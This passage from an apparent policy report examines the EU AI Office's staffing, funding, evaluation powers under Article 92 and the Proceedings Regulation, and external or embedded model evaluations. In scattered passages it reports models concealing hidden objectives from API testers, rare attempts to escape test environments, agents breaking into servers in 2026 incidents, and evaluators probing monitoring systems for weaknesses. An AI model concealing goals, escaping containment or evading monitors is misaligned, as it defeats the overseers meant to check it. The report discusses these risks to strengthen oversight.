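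The Commission could speed up recruitment on its own, but changing the pay scales would mean amending staff rules that cover all the EU institutions. A separate AI agency would not avoid the problem because EU agencies follow the same rules. The Commission could also use an existing provision that allows exceptions to the citizenship requirement, although this is politically sensitive. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew within days after objections from France and from members of the European Parliament. An exception for a few junior specialists in biological risk would attract much less attention, and would probably help the Office more than a small pay rise.

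### More work from the Digital Omnibus on AI

Parliament and the Council gave the AI Office more to supervise while it was struggling to fill posts. Before the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Office's exclusive enforcement role was limited to GPAI models, while national authorities checked AI systems once they were on the market (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). The Omnibus transferred part of the national authorities' work to the Office, which now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, and systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines covered by the DSA. The Council of the EU summarised the proposal as "centralising oversight over a large number of AI systems".

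For example, OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the Office is now responsible for checking whether ChatGPT follows the Act's rules for AI systems as well as whether the model follows Chapter V. There is a good case for this, since the same documents and company staff are relevant to both questions, and 27 national authorities would otherwise each have to understand ChatGPT separately. But it reduces the national authorities' workload by adding to the Office's.

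The Office planned to hire 53 people for that work, to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Office grew by about 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026, and the contract posts should add about 40. The new duties could absorb nearly all of these roughly 60 people and leave staffing for the supervision of GPAI models about the same as before.

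This is less alarming for now because the rules for high-risk systems, which will bring much of the extra work, do not start to apply until December 2027. But the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes already apply, and the Office also has to read what arrives through its new complaint channels. The Office could share some of the burden with others in the Commission, which has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface has proposed that the AI Office and the DSA team link their work on risk and rate risks on a common scale. This would at least stop two teams in the same department from asking OpenAI for the same information.

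### How much time each model gets

A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean for supervision. The inputs are assumptions, except that the first follows from Virkkunen's statement that most of a unit of about 40 are technical:

- 25 people in the safety unit can examine a model or judge a company's tests;
- each works 220 days a year after holidays and leave;
- half of that time goes to particular models, and the rest to guidelines, meetings, training and support for the scientific panel;
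- ten providers each release three GPAI models with systemic risk a year, which makes 30 models.

The unit then has 25 × 220 × 0.5 = 2,750 technical staff-days a year, or about 92 for each model. That would occupy a team of five for less than four weeks. If the team divided its time equally among biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, each risk would get 23 days of one specialist's time. This is enough to read a Model Report closely and ask good questions, but probably too little to design new tests, run them and defend the results against the company's own experts.

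The table compares this with two larger units, assuming the same technical share (about 62%). In the middle row, half of the 40 contract posts go to the safety unit.

| Size of the safety unit | Technical staff | Staff-days for models | Days per model (30 models) | Days per model (10 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (2026) | 25 | 2,750 | 92 | 275 |
| 60 (after the new posts) | 37 | 4,070 | 136 | 407 |
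| 160 | 100 | 11,000 | 367 | 1,100 |

The number of models is the weakest assumption. It could easily double if the Office had to treat every significant update as a new model, which would halve the time per model. The calculation also leaves out investigations. Five technical staff investigating one company full time for six months would use 550 staff days, a fifth of the unit's annual total, so full investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic would use two fifths.

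If the current unit examined only the ten most worrying models in depth and relied on documents for the other 20, it could spend 275 days on each of the ten, three times as many as if it treated all 30 equally. Adding 20 people would raise the time per model by less than half. The Office should therefore set its priorities now, whatever happens to its budget, though the dangerous model could turn out to be one of the 20 it doesn't examine in depth.

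### Proposals for more staff and a bigger budget

Voss made the first prominent proposal in December 2024, calling for the compliance and safety units to have over 200 staff by the end of 2025. He wrote that only about 30 of the Office's 85 staff were then working specifically on implementing the Act, while the UK institute had over 150 staff and no law to implement. He also pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce the DSA, and argued that the AI rules deserved the same ambition. He thought most of the new staff should work on the most advanced models, because the Office needed expertise in every systemic risk, as well as in law and markets, and had to keep pace with the technology.

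Voss's target covers the same two units as Politis' figure of 71. Seven months after Voss's deadline, those units had about a third of the staff he wanted, and with all 40 contract posts they would have just over half. Voss was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026, when he told POLITICO that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

The most common staffing target is now 160. Christoph attributes it to a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter to EU leaders. The report found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. The two accounts probably describe the same proposal at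 different stages.

The proposed 160 staff are separate from the 160 people that the whole Office hoped to employ by the end of 2025, most of whom would not have supervised models. AI Founders compares the proposed figure with 36 people it describes as regulating the AI ecosystem of the entire EU, but those 36 are only the safety unit, and national authorities enforce most of the Act. The proposed figure is more than four times the staff of the safety unit and slightly more than double that of both enforcement units combined. Christoph's phrase "GPAI supervisory capacity" could mean the safety unit alone or both units, because the compliance unit also handles GPAI duties such as copyright.

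AI Founders expects a team of 36 to enforce the rules selectively, mostly in response to complaints. It would expect the Office to check companies systematically once the team reached even half of 160. This fits the calculation above, in which a unit of 160 could spend at least a year of one specialist's time on each of 30 models.

Reaching 160 people by the end of 2030 would take a net gain of nearly 30 a year starting from the safety unit alone, or about 20 a year starting from the combined 71. The whole Office grew by about 38 people a year between December 2024 and July 2026. The higher figure would require three quarters of that growth to go to one unit, whose staff are the hardest for the Office to hire. This is possible, but probably not if most of the posts go to the new duties for AI systems.

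Civil society groups have also called for a budget of about $109 million a year, with DSA enforcement as the benchmark. That is about €92 million at the exchange rate in Transformer's article, or about twice the €46.5 million in funding that Transformer reports for the Office. The UK institute began with £100 million, or about $135 million. It is not clear that either the €46.5 million or the £100 million is an annual budget, so the comparison is rough.

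Salaries would account for little of the $109 million budget. If all 160 people in Pour Demain's proposal earned $120,000, the top of the advertised range, their salaries would total about $19 million a year. Pensions, offices and support staff might double that. This would still leave most of the budget for computing power, outside specialists and secure facilities, which a regulator that runs its own tests would need.

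The DSA is a reasonable benchmark in that the same Commission department directly supervises a limited number of very large companies under both laws. It also gives some idea of what a well-staffed team can produce, as Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 DSA enforcement actions in roughly half a year. But much of a platform's behaviour is visible to anyone with an account, while testing a model for dangerous abilities requires special access and equipment. The AI Office has fewer companies to supervise and probably higher costs for each, so the DSA budget cannot show whether $109 million is the right amount.

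### Charging the companies

The Office does not control its own funding. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* made it part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department for digital policy, and subject to that department's annual management plan. Requests for more staff therefore compete with all the department's other work, including its spending on European AI companies. A fee on providers would give enforcement its own source of funding.

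The Commission already charges the largest platforms and search engines an annual supervisory fee under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act. It estimates what supervision will cost and divides the bill mainly according to how many users each service has. A company's total fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. The first round was meant to raise about €45 million.

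The AI Act has no equivalent, so Parliament and the Council would have to create the fee by amendment. The sums would be small for the largest companies. If ten providers shared €92 million equally, each would pay about €9 million a year. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, so a €9 million fee would be about 0.003% of its turnover. It would be a serious burden for a smaller European developer such as Mistral, so each provider's share would have to depend on its size.

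The DSA's cap would be a poor way to do that. Because it depends on net income, a company with €100 billion in profit pays at most €50 million, while a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however much work it creates for the regulator. Meta has complained that this leaves profitable platforms paying for the others. The problem would be worse for AI, where developers often spend more on computing than they earn. Raising €92 million under the same cap would require providers with a combined net income of €184 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft might pay most of the bill, while a loss-making company would pay nothing, even if its agents had broken into someone else's servers.

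Turnover would be a better basis because the Act already uses it to calculate fines, and companies cannot reduce it by spending more on chips. A flat charge for each model above 10^25 FLOP would match the Office's workload more closely, but it would give companies a small additional reason to understate their training compute.

Meta and TikTok challenged their DSA fees, and in September 2025 the General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the Commission's fee decisions. It ruled that the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users in a delegated act, not in the individual decisions. The court did not object to charging platforms for their supervision, and it left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake. A law creating an AI fee should therefore contain the formula or state clearly that a delegated act will contain it. Otherwise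 companies could easily challenge the fee on the same ground.

Relying on fees might make the Office reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, but the risk is lower here because companies could neither choose their regulator nor negotiate the amount. The more serious limitation is that fees could pay for more posts, but the Office would still have to fill them under the EU's existing pay scales and citizenship rules. Fees would help most if the Office could also spend them on computing and outside experts.

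### Contractors, shared testing and better tools

Expertise may be a better target than headcount. Five people who know how to test a model for biological risk are more useful to the Office than 50 who do not, and the Office can get such experts' help without employing them.

One option is to hire outside experts for particular jobs. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a specialist firm can pay market salaries and employ people of any nationality, which avoids most of the obstacles described above. A contract can also end when the work does, whereas a permanent specialist in one narrow risk may have little to do for part of the year. The main difficulty is that the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models is, in Christoph's words, "thinner still" than the Office's own staff. Contractors can make 40 good people much more productive,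 but they are little use without experts inside the Office who can tell them what to test and notice when their answers are wrong.

The Office could also share the work with other public bodies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already supports the department that the Office belongs to. Outside the EU, the UK institute has more than three times as many technical staff as the number assumed for the safety unit in the calculation above. The EU, the UK, the United States, Japan and South Korea all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Christoph notes that the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations, and the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. The signatories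 of the open letter to EU leaders also want the EU to support a Technology Stability Board, an idea that Uuk says came from Canada.

Sharing makes most sense for methods. If the UK institute has developed a good test of whether a model can break out of a restricted environment, the AI Office can use it instead of developing a worse one. Sharing results is harder. An institute that gets access to a model through a voluntary agreement may have promised to keep its findings confidential, and a company might stop cooperating if it expected those findings to reach a regulator that can fine it. The Commission would also have to defend any decision in court with evidence it could explain, which is difficult if another government ran the test and will not disclose the details. A dispute with the US or UK government could also end the arrangement when the Commission most needed it. For legal decisions,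 the Office should at least be able to repeat the most important tests itself.

Software could also save a lot of staff time. The groups behind the open letter want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing use and evaluation results, which depends more on technical capability than on the number of officials. AI models can already do much of the routine work, such as comparing a new Model Report with the previous one, checking whether a company's answers contradict each other, or running a standard set of tests whenever a provider updates its model. In the calculation above, tools that let technical staff spend 75% of their time on models instead of 50% would add as many days of work on models as hiring 12 or 13 more technical staff.

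The Office would have to choose its AI tools carefully, because the most capable models come from the companies it supervises. It would be unwise to use OpenAI's model to check OpenAI's paperwork for gaps, or to send one company's trade secrets to a competitor's servers. The Office could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, though that model would be somewhat less capable. This would require a secure computing cluster and a few engineers to maintain it. A budget increase could pay for the cluster within a year, but judging by past recruitment, hiring the engineers would take longer.

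## The Commission's access to models for its own evaluations

The AI Office can make only limited use of engineers and a computing cluster if it has no more access to a model than a paying customer. Article 92 of the Act entitles the Commission to much more access, and the Proceedings Regulation of July 2026 sets out the details. The Commission has not yet announced an evaluation under these rules, so the best evidence on how they might work is the legal text and what companies and campaigners asked for while the Commission was writing it.

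### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a GPAI model on two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if its answers to a request for information were insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The second ground covers only GPAI models with systemic risk, but the Office can use it without an alert or a prior request for information.

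In either case the Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. The Board has no veto, but consulting it takes time. The Commission's request for access must then state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing, so the company knows roughly what the Commission is looking for before the tests begin.

The Commission published a draft of the Proceedings Regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The final version entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, argued in the consultation that access to a model should be "only a measure of last resort" (*Consultation on detailed arrangements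 on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings*, 2026).

The Act comes close to what CCIA Europe wants for compliance checks, because the Commission must first request information, but it doesn't require this step for evaluations of systemic risk. CCIA Europe also relies on the Act's confidentiality rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* and allow authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary". Those rules limit how much data the Commission may request, but they don't restrict when it may start an evaluation. A general last-resort rule would add a condition that Parliament and the Council left out of the Act.

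BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with the company before every access request. The Commission left the dialogue optional, as it is in the Act. A short dialogue will often save everyone trouble, but a company could use a compulsory one to delay an evaluation.

### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send prompts to a model and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the full name of the Proceedings Regulation, is much more specific. Under Article 2, access may include:

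- APIs and "internal access", which the Regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model, which presumably covers its instructions, its tools and the values it computes on the way to an answer.

Access may also include, "but is not limited to", everything the provider's own employees can use. BSA had asked the Commission to delete the reference to employees, and CCIA Europe warned that including it would set a dangerous precedent. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that an employee standard would vary between providers. This was a fair criticism, since a company that gave its staff little access could have offered the Commission equally little. The words "not limited to" address this by allowing access beyond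 what employees have, which is not the solution the companies wanted.

BSA also wanted the Commission to drop source code from the list. Since the Act names source code, leaving it out of the Regulation would not have removed the Commission's power to request access to it. BSA's objection to the word "modify" is stronger. It called Article 92 "an evaluation power, not an intervention power" and worried that the Commission might alter a model that customers were using. Testers often need to change something, for example by turning off a filter to find out what the filter was doing. They can usually do this on a separate copy, and the Commission could promise to do so in each access decision.

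The companies did get one general limit in the final text, which requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had complained that the draft didn't tie the extent of access to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) had suggested "necessary and proportionate". "Appropriate" is looser, but proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so the courts would probably apply it anyway.

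The Commission did not resolve BSA's question about hosting. Many providers run their models on another company's cloud, and they cannot give the Commission access to servers they do not control. This is less of a problem for models with downloadable weights, because the Commission can download the weights and run its own copy.

Providers must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. A limit on the number of prompts can ruin a test for rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment in one of every 1,000 runs on average. Testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). That takes a month at 100 runs a day, but one day at 3,000. Article 2 does not specify who pays for the computing.

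### What a test through an interface can miss

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels, each revealing more and putting more at risk than the last.

| Level | What testers can do | What it can reveal | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Misuse, if testers get a version without safeguards |
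| Grey-box | See the probabilities of possible outputs and some internal values; retrain the model on their own data | More precise estimates, and a better idea of the most the model can do | Clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | See and change all the internal values; retrain the model towards goals they choose | Hidden abilities or behaviour that prompts alone do not bring out | Reconstruction or theft of the model |

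*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds access to things outside the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. It notes that outsiders rarely get more than API access, and that developers decide whether to grant even that. Unlike most outsiders, the Commission can require developers to give it access.

Evaluators who have only an API can miss an objective that a model conceals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only an API did not. The API team could see only the model's answers, and a model that conceals its objective can give an acceptable answer to every question. The other team could look for traces of the objective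 in the weights and training data.

The game does not show how much the weights contributed and how much the training data did. This matters because Article 2 does not list training data. To obtain it, the Commission would have to rely on the list being open-ended, or use a request for information.

Deeper access does not always help, though. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit models, varying how far each auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and capacity mattered more than access for measuring whether a simple classifier favoured one group over another, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In a third task, spotting lies by four language models, most of the benefit of access came from the first internal layer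 the auditor could see, and more access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The models in these experiments were much smaller than the ones the AI Office worries about most, so the exact results may not carry over. But the second task resembles the Commission's position when it suspects a company of misleading it. Someone who tests through an API cannot easily tell whether the answers come from the model that customers use or from a better-behaved version. Access to the weights and hosting infrastructure makes this much easier to check. If the Commission only wants to find out whether a model gives worse advice to women than to men, it probably needs many prompts and has little reason to ask for the weights.

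### Switching off the company's logs

The Commission changed several of the draft's rules after the consultation. PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* both describe the draft in some detail, and respondents to the consultation pointed out what it lacked.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to "disable" logging |
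| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required, including relevant family circumstances |
| Experts' contracts with providers | Commission considers the previous 12 months | Commission considers at least the previous 12 months, and contracts with any provider |
| Providers' objections to an expert | No procedure | Provider may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Dismissal of an expert | No rule | Commission may dismiss on three grounds |

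Nearly every side criticized the logging rule, but the Commission's only concession was to delete the words "and remove". Without them, a company may have to stop recording the Commission's access during the tests, but it can apparently keep its logging software and turn it back on afterwards.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the rule (Uuk, 2026). A company that can watch the Commission's tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. It could also save the questions and train its next model to answer them well, and the Commission would then need new ones.

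CCIA Europe replied that providers of models with systemic risk are legally required to protect those models and need logs to do so. BSA added that a company without logs cannot check whether the Commission used its access only for the stated purpose. The strongest objection came from the Actuarial Association of Europe, which said that without a record of what the testers did, the Commission may find it harder to justify any later measure against the company. The association's members use these models in insurance and pensions and have no obvious reason to side with the developers.

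The legal conflict is avoidable, because the Commission may switch off only the logging that tracks its own access, and only "to the extent necessary". The company's other security systems can keep running. The evidence problem is more serious. The incidents of 2026 began during tests, and if a model escaped during an evaluation with the logs off, it might be impossible to work out how. The Regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log.

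BSA's proposal of a jointly agreed logging protocol is a good starting point. For example, the company's system could keep a full encrypted record, with the Commission holding the key until the evaluation ends. The company would be unable to read the questions during the test, and both sides would have the same evidence afterwards. The Commission could then withhold any questions it wanted to reuse. It could include these arrangements in an access decision without changing the Regulation.

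### Choosing and dismissing the experts

Article 4 of the Proceedings Regulation lets the Commission find independent experts through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use an EU procurement procedure. It can also turn the results of a call into a standing list. The AI Office recruits slowly, so the Commission should start that list before it needs the experts.

CCIA Europe objected to the direct appointment of panel members, arguing that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models. However, Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "including from the scientific panel". CCIA Europe's worry about impartiality is more reasonable, because someone who voted to issue an alert about a model would then be testing whether the alert was right. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, requires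 a check on whether an evaluation would compromise the expert's current panel work. It does not require a check on whether that panel work would compromise the evaluation, but the Commission could avoid appointing anyone who had voted on the alert.

Neither regulation specifies the skills an evaluator needs. The Act requires expertise in AI, but many people with that expertise have never tested an advanced model. The actuaries asked for guidance that would bring in people with strong statistical skills, and Uuk wanted evaluators to have experience testing GPAI models. The Commission can still include both in its call for experts. It has already held a workshop on the subject, according to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

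The new declaration of interest covers anything that might compromise an expert's independence or that others might reasonably see as doing so. The Proceedings Regulation takes this definition from the rules for the scientific panel, but not the duty to publish the declarations. The public can therefore read the declarations of evaluators who sit on the panel, but not necessarily those of evaluators from testing firms. Uuk had asked for publication, which is already the practice at the EU's medicines and food safety agencies. The Commission could make publication a condition of appointment.

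Companies can now object to an expert, as CCIA Europe wanted, but they have no veto. Their observations can lead to a dismissal only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. A suspicion of bias would not be enough, though a copy of the expert's recent contract with a competitor might be. The Regulation sets no deadline for objections and does not require the Commission to name the expert before the tests start. The rule on dismissal also mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4, when they are in paragraph 5. A court would probably see what the Commission meant, but the Commission should correct the reference before it causes a dispute.

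The Commission may also dismiss an expert if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information. Uuk had asked that the Commission be obliged to remove a compromised expert, but the final text uses "may". The difference is probably small in practice, because a company could use the expert's conflict of interest to challenge any decision based on the evaluation.

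### Unprotected versions, longer tests and published results

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of those the models don't refuse. Testing only the finished product can fail to show what the model could do if someone got past these safeguards. Uuk therefore asked the Commission to make clear that it can demand versions without the safeguards, as well as the version on sale.

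The Regulation does not mention unprotected versions, but it probably covers them. If a company's employees can use one, the Commission can ask for the same access. The company might argue that the unprotected version is a separate model that it never placed on the market, which would revive the dispute about whether the Act covers testing. A sentence in the Regulation would have helped to prevent that argument. Access to an unprotected version is less intrusive than most of what Article 2 already lists. Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box access, because testers can use the model without seeing the company's weights or code. The main risk is that a dishonest tester could misuse the model, for example to plan a cyberattack.

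Uuk also wanted the length of an evaluation to depend on how complex and risky the model is. The Regulation sets no minimum length. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most outside evaluations, but that the testers of two of Anthropic's 2025 models had a week. They argue that testers can usually find only obvious problems in one to three weeks, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

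The Commission can solve this without a new rule, since it decides how long it needs access, but it is short of staff. An evaluation by five people over 20 days would take 100 staff-days. If the safety unit divided its time equally among 30 models, it would have 92 staff-days for each, slightly less than that evaluation needs. A legal minimum period for every evaluation might only lead the Commission to do fewer of them.

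Hungary has suggested going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The AI Office is also interested in embedded evaluations and has invited experts to a workshop on them, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* shows. The Commission could probably send a team to a company's offices for a particular evaluation, but a permanent team would be difficult to justify under Article 92, which requires a stated purpose and reasons for each request. A permanent team would need the company's agreement or a change in the Act.

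Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but misses important decisions companies make about what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. No law makes companies disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. This would complement an evaluation well, because the Commission might repeat a company's tests, get the same results and still not know why the company thought they were good enough.

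The public may learn even less, because the Regulation does not require the Commission to publish anything about an evaluation. Uuk asked for a summary of the findings with trade secrets removed. The confidentiality rules would limit what the summary could include, but they do not forbid publishing one. The Commission already has to publish the scientific panel's opinions, with a similar exception for secrets, so it is odd that it can keep the result of a full evaluation secret.

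The Commission has good reason to delay publishing a summary that might reveal a weakness the company has not yet fixed or prejudice an open case. But insurers, hospitals and other businesses that depend on a model have an interest in knowing whether it passed, and without any published results Parliament cannot tell whether the Commission is using its powers. A short notice after the evaluation, giving the version tested, the level of access, the time spent and the main conclusion, would reveal very little sensitive information.

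### Independence, expertise and the risk of leaks

The best people to evaluate an advanced model have often worked for a company that makes one. The Act requires Commission-appointed experts to be independent of every provider, not just the one whose model they are testing. Under the Proceedings Regulation, the Commission must "take into account" an expert's contracts over at least the previous year, along with shared ownership, management, staff or resources, but it does not have to reject an expert because of them.

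Uuk proposed phasing in stricter rules. Experts could not have current ties to a provider, including research funding, free computing or a seat on an advisory board, but until 2 August 2028 past ties would not count against them. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. The Commission would also consider ties from the two years before those 12 months, but only ties to the company under evaluation. In return, experts could not take a job with any provider for a year after their appointment.

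Exempting past ties is sensible. Someone who left Google six months ago may know exactly where to look for problems in another company's model, and the Commission needs such people in 2026. It can already appoint them under the final text if it is satisfied that they are now independent. But the exemption would also let someone who had just left OpenAI evaluate OpenAI's model, which is too generous. Shares that a former employee still owns should also count as a current tie.

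The ban on later employment is harder to judge. It would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but a specialist might refuse a few weeks' work for the Commission if it meant a year away from the industry. A duty to report a new job would burden experts less. The Regulation already requires outside lawyers and experts who read the Commission's unredacted file for a company to do this for three years after the investigation. It places no such duty on the Commission's own evaluators, who may have seen much more.

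CCIA Europe wanted stricter rules of another kind, objecting that the same expert could evaluate competing companies and leak one company's secrets to another, and that giving them all the same advice might leave them with the same weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues agree that evaluators can pass on knowledge without meaning to. Under the final text, the Commission is to consider an expert's earlier evaluations, but these do not automatically disqualify the expert.

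Banning experts from examining more than one company would be very expensive. Without a ban, four specialist teams, one each for biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, could examine ten companies in turn. With one, the Commission would need 40 teams and would lose people who could compare one company's safeguards with another's. Secrecy obligations are a better protection, and the Regulation strengthens them by extending the Act's cybersecurity and deletion duties to the experts, as CCIA Europe had asked.

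If a model's weights are stolen, the company cannot take back the copy, and no secrecy obligation can undo the theft. For this reason, BSA wanted the Commission to give up access to weights and use controlled APIs or secure environments in the company's custody instead. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can do much of their white-box work this way, through an interface that shows them the model's internal values while the weights stay on the company's servers.

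For most evaluations, the Commission should test the model on the company's machines, with an encrypted log, although this gives the company more opportunity to watch the tests or interfere with them. Taking a copy of the model would let the Commission test in private, but it would have to protect the copy from criminals and foreign governments. It should take a copy only when it has reason to think the company is manipulating the tests, and only once it has somewhere safe to keep it.

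## Outside evaluation and audits arranged by the companies

The Commission can test only a few models itself, so most outside scrutiny of GPAI models will have to come from people the companies give access to. Some of them run evaluations, which test a model, for example by trying to get it to plan a cyberattack. Others do audits, which check whether a company did what it said it would, such as having staff read every alarm from the software that monitors its AI agents. A model can do well in an evaluation even if nobody reads the alarms, and a company can pass an audit by following poor procedures.

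*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes what a meaningful certification would require for high-risk AI systems such as automatic brakes. An authority would first decide how often a system may fail and under what conditions. Testers would then calculate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate and compare it with the permitted rate. Aircraft makers already work this way, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation for critical functions such as flight control.

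The EU has no such number for GPAI models, and testing a model against one would be difficult. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. Levy and Perl's method needs fewer runs, but it relies on a statistical assumption that does not always hold, and it measures accidental errors, not failures that someone deliberately causes. A certificate for a GPAI model would therefore guarantee more than anyone can currently verify. The more useful proposals concern evaluations and audits.

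### What the Act and the Code of Practice require

The Act lets providers of GPAI models with systemic risk do all their own testing, since Recital 114 allows either internal or independent external testing. The Act also does not require these providers to commission audits.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter is stricter. In Appendix 3.5, signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the signatories' own testing. An evaluator counts as independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and the company does not control its conclusions. The company may still pay for the work. The Code does not specify when payment becomes dependence, but an evaluator with only one large customer would probably not count as independent.

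There are two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluator if it has shown that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The exception for similarly safe models spares companies a lot of repetitive work. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training a large model and two smaller ones at the same time, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and protects the smaller two in a similar way, it has little more to do for them.

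The company can use this exception only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the company must know of no other change that makes the new model riskier. The older model can be one that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it. This loophole is shrinking without any change to the rules, because today's most advanced models are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

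The exception for failed searches is more open to abuse, because a company can make evaluators refuse by offering them too little access or forbidding them to publish. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office should ask any company that relies on this exception what terms it offered, which it can do through a request for information.

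Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, which according to the Future of Life Institute can include the model's internal values, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, in a paper on levels of access, complain that the Code does not define how much access is appropriate in practice. The Code is more specific about privacy, and bars companies from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This rule addresses the problem that led the Commission to demand control over logging in its own tests.

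The Decoder reported that an early draft of the Code mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester before a model's release. The final text leaves the arrangements for outside testing to the company, which must include any available outside reports in its Model Report or explain why there are none. The AI Office can read this material, although confidentiality agreements may limit what the company includes.

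### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing began well before the Code. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they tested areas such as deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Outside testers usually work through an API shortly before release, and they learn little about how a company uses its models internally, which is where the incidents of summer 2026 began.

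*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting evaluators inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

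In the summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. This work was harder because they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. A month later, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, study whether models behave as their developers intend. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that analyses how models work internally.

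| Company and evaluator | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
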